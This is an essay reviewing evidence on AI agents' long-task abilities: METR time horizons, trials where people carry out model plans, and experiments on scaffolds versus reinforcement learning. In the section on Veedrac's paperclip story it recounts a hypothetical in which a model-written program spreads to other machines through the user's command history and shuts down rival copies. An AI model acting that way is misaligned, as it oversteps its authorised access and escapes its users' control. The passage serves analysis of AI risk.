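| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

Going from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's current estimate, but the two measurements used different tasks because the latest report added longer and harder ones.

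Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. The November figure was close to her original guess.

Her change of mind partly reflects how uncertain the estimates had become. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Agents were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, and few long ones were left to tell the best models apart. The task set METR introduced in January 2026 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up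 to 20%.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their individual lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had misjudged the human times by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, all the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

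The same proportional increase in task length may not add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. So advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was a much smaller achievement than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

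### A constant rate of failure

A 50% chance of success is too low for most practical purposes. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out what an agent can do at higher reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

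success(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50% time horizon, which is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is LeCun's pⁿ with each minute counted as a step. A horizon of 59 minutes corresponds to a 1.2% chance of failure per minute, and a horizon of 27 hours to about 0.04%.

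To find the horizon at 80% reliability, set the formula equal to 0.8:

t = T × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 T.

METR's original study measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
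| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. The prediction for GPT-5 is much less accurate. For a horizon of 27 hours, his model predicts 8.7 hours at 80% reliability and 23 minutes at 99%. GPT-5's ratio would instead give an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

The model may fail because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's failures therefore depended much more on which task it had than on chance mistakes along the way.

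Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make agents seem to become more reliable as they go along when they don't. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.1, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and about 37% of three-hour tasks. Ord's formula predicts 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The agent's hourly chance of failing seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

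Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In 2026, after others fitted more flexible curves to METR's data, he concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish this either, because the same curve could come from agents whose chance of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task, depending on how much the tasks differ.

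Zhao therefore compared the same task at two lengths, using two open models that write out their reasoning. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on average at the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that long tasks are hard partly because there is more to keep track of from the start.

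People's success also falls more slowly than Ord's formula predicts as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, people succeeded at about 50% of 90-minute tasks. A constant rate of failure would reduce that to about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the figures combined people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern even if no one corrected anything.

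### Moving Bun to another language

Some engineers have used agents on projects much longer than METR's tasks. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described how he moved it to Rust, another language, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his count of 535,496 lines in the old program, excluding comments, and his estimate that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it. The port took 11 days. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

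One engineer supervised the work. Sumner chose the project because he was tired of worrying about crashes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the method "extremely sophisticated", with trial runs before the main work and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults in the new code. So a person supplied the aim and designed much of the process for catching mistakes.

The port also had an advantage few projects have, because the Zig version already defined what the Rust version should do. A difference in behaviour usually meant an error, so the enormous job could be split into pieces and checked against the existing program. Sumner's experience is good evidence that agents can keep to a fixed aim through work that would take humans months, but the agents didn't have to work out what a good result would be.

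### Tasks without a checkable answer

An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice, and most results on long tasks come from work with fast and reliable feedback.

METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions, and success doesn't depend on knowing a company's history or dealing with colleagues. The professionals METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours but might take an experienced one much less. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. Their scores also dropped substantially when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of using an automatic test.

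The November 2026 report included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did find that models were improving at work that is hard to score. But an agent may stay on such a task throughout and still produce something of little value, and a measure of coherence alone wouldn't reveal this.

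Progress may be slower on such tasks too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify, because automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the difference between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability was 133 times his central figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes of human work) and 177 times his figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

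Part of this difference comes from Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours, which he converted from scores on a different index. METR's own November report found about the same length at only 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon was really between 5 and 9 hours, as the ratios for GPT-5 and Ord's model suggest, it would still be roughly 25 to 45 times as long as the figure for OpenAI. Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of tasks, since staff can give an AI a job that nobody could do with the information supplied. Naam discusses this objection, but he thinks the companies' data are a better guide to real research work than the benchmark.

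## Can people carry out the plans of a model that never acts itself?

The agents that rewrote Bun ran their own commands. Many people who hoped to get hard tasks done without a goal-directed AI imagined a simpler arrangement, in which a model writes the plan and people carry it out. How well this works depends heavily on whether those people can come back and ask the model what to do next.

### Fixed and revised plans

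Imagine the manager of a paint factory who wants to make a new colour on an old mixing machine. She expects to need ten trial batches, and each may come out too thin, too thick or about right. If she can ask a model for advice only once, a plan that covers every possible sequence of results needs up to

3¹⁰ = 59,049

branches. If she reports back after each batch, she needs to ask only ten questions. This is Soares's argument about long research projects on a smaller scale.

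A fixed plan can sometimes be much shorter. If the right adjustment depends only on the latest batch, three instructions are enough. If it depends on how many batches came out each way, but not in what order, ten batches can produce only 66 different sets of counts. But a short rule works only if its author knew in advance which results would matter. None of the 59,049 branches covers a batch that has the right thickness but smells of burning, which the manager could mention if she were able to report back.

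After each batch, the manager looks at the result and the model plans the next step. She also has to include the earlier questions and answers in each new prompt, or use a chat program that does this for her. Ten questions and ten answers of 100 words each would have exceeded GPT-3's context window, though they take up very little of a modern one.

The manager supplies the memory and the senses. She also supplies the persistence, because the model won't follow up on the sixth batch unless she prompts it. Together they can pursue one aim for months, but the project ends if she loses interest. Programs have since taken over much of her role in work done on computers.

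### What the model doesn't know

A model's weights can't contain information about anything that happened after its training. They are also unlikely to include what this factory pays for pigment, or that one of its valves sticks. A model that only answers questions can't check a calendar or inspect the machine, so somebody has to give it this information.

People can often easily give a model the information it needs to produce a usable plan. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial of medical advice published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, describes a conversation in which a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and also the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK. The British number had probably appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, and the user only needed to tell it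 which country they were in.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, dealt with the same problem when they built an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya. GPT-4's advice to a small shop owner might have been to raise money from venture capitalists, so they added a description of Kenyan small businesses to the prompt. This made the advice more likely to be asking relatives for money or starting a "chama", an informal cooperative.

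Other facts are missing because nobody has measured them or thought to collect them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o decided how to manage a plot of farmland for a whole growing season, including when to irrigate and how much fertiliser to use, and people carried out its decisions. The plot's yield was in the top third in a competition with experienced farmers, but it used irrigation water less efficiently than average. The model struggled when it had no current weather forecast, didn't know what irrigation cost, or had no data on how conditions varied across the field. A farmer could look up the forecast and type it in, but mapping the field would take instruments and time.

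This was only one plot, and the researchers sometimes adjusted the model's advice, so they deserve some of the credit. One of them, Nipuna Chamara, later won a category of the 2025 competition with the help of AI, according to *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026).

Some knowledge is hard to put into a prompt. An experienced machine operator may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. A photograph or recording can help, but only if the user realises it might matter.

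### Advice to Kenyan businesses

In 2023, Otis and colleagues tested their adviser on 640 business owners. They chose about half at random to use it through WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit.

The average combined opposite effects on weaker and stronger businesses. Businesses that had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while the stronger half did about 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain just includes zero, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

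*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the trial by Otis and colleagues, reports that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In their first account, the team thought that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems, an explanation they later dropped. Their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, gives examples. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Among the stronger owners, one rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another sold cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

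This explanation fits the data, but the researchers came to it only after looking through the results, so it is less secure than the finding it explains. If it is right, the adviser's value depended on a skill that many of the people who most needed advice lacked. A better model might have left out the generic suggestions, or collected enough information about each business to predict that a price cut would hurt it, and the owner's judgement would then have mattered less.

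People can also fail to ask a model for help where it would be useful. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which researchers showed some of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest.

### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to act as if they were the patient at home. In one, a student develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

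The experimenters also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talks to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

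The first drop came partly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant facts. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

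The second drop came from the participants' choices. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. People without a language model were more likely to name a relevant condition than those who used one.

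The users were only partly responsible for these results. Given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so a user who passed on every fact and followed every recommendation would still have done the wrong thing in more than four cases out of ten.

Whether missing facts are the user's fault is also debatable. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, and a good doctor asks for what is missing. In seven of the 16 conversations with an incomplete first message, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. A model that asked better questions would lose less information, so the model is partly responsible for what users leave out. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are both old by now, and newer models may be better at asking.

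### Novices and scientists in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of whether a model's knowledge helps untrained people do physical work. They studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks chosen because of concern about the misuse of biology. A random half could use the leading language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

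Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters 12%. But people with language models got further on most individual steps, and an analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have raised the chance of success substantially or lowered it slightly.

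The trial can't rule out a useful effect on the main result, because so few people in either group finished. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is much stronger evidence against the idea that models of that period could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach it better than text. The models also gave wrong answers in one of the main tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. But 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, so they may have missed some available help.

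Novices gain more when a correct written answer completes the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests, which required no handling of equipment, from about 5% to over 17%.

Skilled people can get much more out of a model's plans. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA. Scientists carried them out, gave the model the results and answered its questions, but offered no ideas of their own. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original method from the same amount of DNA.

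This is very close to the arrangement in the paint factory, although most of the gain did not come from revising the plan. GPT-5 improved one stage of the method over five rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next, and made it 2.6 times as efficient. For the other stage, it wrote 13 proposals at once, and the best of these gave a 36-fold improvement. Because the stages were different, we can't conclude from these figures that revision is unimportant, but a single batch of ideas can be very valuable if somebody can test them all. The scientists also weeded out false successes by repeating the eight best reactions from the five rounds, many of which had smaller effects than before.

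OpenAI tested its own product, on a problem it chose because success was easy to measure and each experiment took only a day or two. Comparing its results with those of Hong and colleagues' trial therefore does not cleanly show how experts and novices differ.

METR (2026), in an article by a co-author of the novice trial, explains that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it. A poor result could therefore reflect a limit in either one. OpenAI's experiment comes closer to measuring the model's maximum capability, since trained people carried out its instructions. The Kenyan trial reveals very little about GPT-4's maximum capability because nobody tested how a skilled manager would have done by following all its advice. Large trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were still in the laboratory.

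### The speed of the person

A person who has to read each of the model's answers, act on it and type in the result may take 30 seconds even for a simple computer command. At that rate, 2,000 commands would take almost 17 hours, while a program that needed one second for each would finish in about 33 minutes. More people wouldn't help much if each command depended on the result of the last. The delay is a serious handicap against security staff who are changing passwords in the meantime, but it hardly matters in a laboratory where every experiment takes a day.

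Two experiments with a robot dog give some idea of the difference. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams, one with access to Claude, and programmed the robot to fetch beach balls. In a second phase in 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy had a newer model operate the robot without a human team. On the four tasks that everyone completed, it took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, according to the technology site AI Beat (2026). The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The newer model was also more capable than the one used in the first experiment, so removing the people explains only part of the 19-fold difference between its time and that of the team with Claude.

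### Plans that people can't check

People don't need to understand a plan if they can easily test each step. OpenAI's scientists could try a proposal and count the results without first deciding whether it was a good idea. The Kenyan owners had no easy test, because a price cut may take months to show its full effect and sales rise and fall for many other reasons. Someone with a sudden headache doesn't have one either, and has to decide whether to call an ambulance before knowing what is wrong.

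If a plan is too complicated to judge and too expensive or dangerous to test, a person can either reject it or trust the model and follow it. Someone who rejects every such plan gets only the help they can understand, however capable the model is. Trusting the model means leaving the decisions to it and only carrying them out, which can work very well. A beginner who copies the moves of a strong chess program will beat a grandmaster, and would do worse by overruling it. Bean and colleagues cite a medical study with a similar result, in which doctors using a language model made worse diagnoses than the model did alone.

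A chess program needs only the position of the pieces, which a beginner can copy exactly. Most tasks outside chess depend on somebody's account of the situation, and a misleading account can lead to bad advice, however faithfully people follow it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service, that included cases in which family or friends had played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this changed the recommendations considerably, mostly towards less urgent care.

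## Did the ability to act come from the program around the model or from its training?

For work on a computer, a program instead of a person can carry out a model's plans and report the results, and that program can be very short. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line to see whether it could work on its own. Systems like this achieved little for several years. Experiments that change only the program, or only the training, suggest that training accounts for much of the later improvement, though even a well-trained model needs some program to run its commands.

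### Why people turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. As he described it, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then displays the result for a person to consider, while the agent carries out the action. A programmer can choose either version, so Karnofsky saw no reason a very capable AI would have to act.

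Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would keep choosing the agent. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. When the person takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. A share-trading firm with such a person in its system would lose to a firm without one.

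People can also make the results worse. Gwern described chess tournaments in which humans and programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People also usually want a result more than advice, and someone who asks for directions would often rather be at the destination already.

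Consumer products give some evidence of this demand. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in six weeks. Many of them may have tried it only once, and the number of accounts doesn't measure how much people let the agent do without checking.

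Gwern's other reason was that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed number. Similarly, an AI can learn more from the same effort if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on each question and what to look up. Gwern also gave a proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

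Developers have since added much of what Gwern listed. Models now use more computation on harder questions, search for information and keep notes. But he used "action" so broadly that it included even the attention mechanism inside networks such as GPT-3. By this standard, GPT-3 was already something of an agent, which makes the claim that agents beat tools harder to test.

The assumption in the proof can also fail. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing missing pieces of Django, a widely used package for building websites. One model with 32 billion parameters, which its developers had trained for use as an agent, scored 66.6 when it simply wrote the code. Its score fell to 39.6 when it could take up to ten steps in a scaffold. With up to 75 steps it scored 63.5, close to its score without the scaffold.

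### The paperclip program

Gwern argues that people turn tools into agents because agents are useful. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (April 2022) imagines a text predictor that suggests this step itself, without any motive for doing so. The predictor has better judgement than any human, but it has no memory or aims and no information about the computer it runs on.

A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes the short program that prompts the model for ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs that code. The program begins every call with a sentence that states that the task is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and that a certain command will call the model again.

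The model can write this program without a secret plan. It only needs to have learned that language models can write simple programs, and to predict that a program of this kind might work. It has no information about how the user calls it, so it makes up the command's name. The program as printed in the story also has a misspelled variable, so it would prompt the model for code to carry out a blank idea.

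The user reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But one of its calls to the model might also have returned a suggestion to tell later calls how much time was left. The program has no place for that information, so the model writes a new version that does. More versions follow, and they spread to other machines using details in the user's command history. Eventually one version starts saving its results in a database and having the model criticise them. It then shuts down the less organised versions.

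The network does not change from beginning to end. All the organisation is in the programs and the text they store. Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean, roughly, how well an answer achieves what the prompt asks for. A sufficiently good answer to the paperclip question may include an agent, because agents are effective. The agent can be crude, since the model supplies the intelligence. The title means that the danger comes from optimality, and agents are only the means by which it does harm.

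One critic thought Veedrac had started with an intuition and built elaborate explanations around it. In particular, the idea that agency and "optimization power" are independent seemed clearly false to the critic on any reasonable definition of the terms. A system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, so planning and acting are hard to separate.

Veedrac replied that the story doesn't depend on a complete plan made in advance. The model produces each step when the program calls it, based on what has happened so far. Veedrac used "agency" mostly to mean carrying out a step in the world, or wanting someone to carry it out, which is different from finding a good next step. In another reply, Veedrac gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which is extremely well optimised for its purpose but isn't an agent.

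The reply deals with the point about planning, but "optimality" is still hard to measure, so it is hard to say in advance how good a model's answers must be before the story could come true. However, people can test the story's claim that a crude loop is enough if the model is good enough.

### How a scaffold works

Modern scaffolds are fairly similar to Veedrac's program. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, treats the loop, the tools and the method of shortening the history as separate design choices. The loop works much as it does in Codex.

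Suppose a shop's website charges for delivery on orders that should get it free, and the owner asks an agent to fix the error. The model might first propose a command that searches the project for the word "delivery". The scaffold checks that its rules allow the command, runs it and returns the result. The model might then propose opening a file, changing a line and running a test. On a long job, the model can save a note for later calls, such as "delivery fee fixed, discount codes still to check". When the text gets too long, the scaffold can prompt the model to summarise the older part.

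The network writes the commands, notes and summaries. Ordinary code does everything else, and that code can be short. For example, the scaffold mini-SWE-agent began as a program of about 100 lines with a single tool, the command line.

### ReAct and Auto-GPT

The basic loop dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model alternate between writing a thought and proposing an action. The prompt contained only one or two worked examples, and the model's weights didn't change. In a text game about household chores, the model succeeded 34 percentage points more often than earlier systems trained on many examples of the game. In a simulated online shop, the advantage was 10 points.

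These were short tasks in small, artificial worlds. Auto-GPT, a free program released in March 2023, applied the same kind of loop to any goal a user gave it, such as researching a market or starting a business. GPT-4 would divide the goal into smaller tasks, search the web and save its findings. Auto-GPT became famous within weeks, but it often repeated itself, lost track of what it had done or followed an irrelevant idea until the user stopped paying for GPT-4.

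More careful tests gave similar results. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on ordinary tasks in working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. The best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed about 78%.

Mistakes built up in these loops, and GPT-4's context window was small. The model's training was also a problem, because it had learned to predict text and then to give single answers that people rated highly. Neither kind of training rewards a model for noticing at step 40 that step 12 was wrong. Text written by people also contains few examples of that kind of work, because they publish finished programs much more often than records of every command they tried.

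Auto-GPT closely resembled the program in Veedrac's story. Its failures showed that the best model of early 2023 wasn't good enough for the crude loop to work, but they don't refute the story, which assumed a much better model.

### Training on checkable tasks

From 2024, developers increasingly relied on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check. An agent attempts a task many times, a program tests each result, and the training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes several examples. DeepSWE, an open coding agent, received a reward only when it completed a task. The Chinese company Alibaba ran 20,000 practice environments in parallel to train its Qwen3-Coder model.

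To isolate the effect of this training, we need tests of the same model before and after it. *SeamlessFlow* (2025) reports results for two general-purpose Qwen3 models in the scaffold SWE-agent. The models trained on about 10,000 tasks based on real problems in 3,500 software projects, and their reward was the share of tests their code passed. *SWE-Master* (2026) covers two other Qwen models, which had first learned to copy examples of successful work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems.

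| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, already trained on examples | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, already trained on examples | 57.8% | 61.4% |

The gains are largest for models that weren't first trained to copy examples, so the two kinds of training probably teach some of the same things.

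It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *SWE-Master*, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score by 3.6 points when the model had one attempt per task. When it had eight attempts and a separate procedure chose among them, the score rose only from 70.2% to 70.8%. This suggests that the training mainly helped the model succeed on the first attempt at tasks it could already do in one attempt out of several.

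*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found a bigger change from reinforcement learning, which raised the share of tasks a model solved at the first attempt from 35.2% to 43.0%, and the share it solved at least once in eight attempts from 51.1% to 60.7%. But the original model, before any of the extra training, had already solved 46.7% at least once in eight attempts, more than the fully trained model solved at the first attempt.

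The same experiment also tested the model on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that the training hadn't covered. The original model solved 2.3% of them. Training it to copy examples raised this to 15.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 20.2%, so most of the gain on these problems came from copying examples.

Training also changes how an agent works. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median number of steps per task fell after training from 150 to 98 on one set of problems and from 102 to 78 on another. The researchers also compared runs where the original model failed and the trained one passed. In these, the trained model was more likely to implement everything the task required and to identify what had to keep working before it changed anything. The researchers chose these runs because the trained model had succeeded, so the comparison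 may make its habits look better than they usually are.

### One model in several scaffolds

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open scaffolds that all used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best solved 147 of 300 problems and the worst solved 102. All five solved the same 52 problems, and 184 were solved by at least one. With a model of that period, the choice of scaffold made a substantial difference.

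The difference seems to be smaller for newer models. The table combines those results with figures from two other papers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) surveys scaffolds, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tests three open models in three scaffolds each.

| Model | Problem set | Number of scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Lite | 5 | 34% | 49% |
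| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |

Part of this trend is inevitable, because scores near 100% can't differ much. The 51 hardest problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2 leave more room for scores to differ. On these, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved between 21 and 32. The scaffold had a bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

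Dan and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to whether a run succeeded. The choice of problem accounted for 32% of the variation, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. All three models were fairly strong, so the model's share would have been much larger if the experiment had included a weaker one like GPT-4o.

The scaffold can still matter a great deal in less familiar work. In *SWE-Test* (2026), models had to find an input that would make a program reach a particular part of its code. Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 16.7% of the time in its developer's own scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one, even though it made more tool calls there. Qwen3.7-Max's success rates were 13.3% and zero, respectively. Developers may well train their models with their own scaffolds. If so, part of this advantage comes from training, and comparing scaffolds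 can't show how much.

Something similar may have happened to ReAct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. All three models did worst with the ReAct-style scaffold. GPT-4o completed four more tasks when it could request tools in a fixed format, which developers now train models to use. The test was small, and repeating one run changed its score by two tasks.

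Chance can also make scaffolds look more different than they are. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 research tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks, or 31%. This looks like evidence that each scaffold suits different problems. However, if every run had an independent 82.1% chance of success, the results would differ on

2 × 0.821 × 0.179 ≈ 29%

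of the tasks anyway. Some tasks are harder than others, which should make two runs agree more often than that, so the scaffolds may have had some effect. To measure it, somebody would have to run each scaffold several times.

A comparison of models in the simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, supports the same conclusion as the other evidence. According to the survey, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in that scaffold, and GPT-5.5 later solved 82.6%. Replacing the model added about 30 points, while giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best available scaffold added 11. Newer models differ in size and training text as well as in reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows only that the improvement is in the network, not which of these differences caused it. But a network that works well in a 100-line program is close to what Veedrac described.

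### The "GPT-6" forecast

Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that adding more layers would not by itself lead to a "GPT-6" that was a true AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved 96.9% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Even if Astra counted as an AGI, it wouldn't prove him wrong, because OpenAI did much more than add layers. OpenAI also trains its leading models with reinforcement learning, and they work through problems in writing before they answer.

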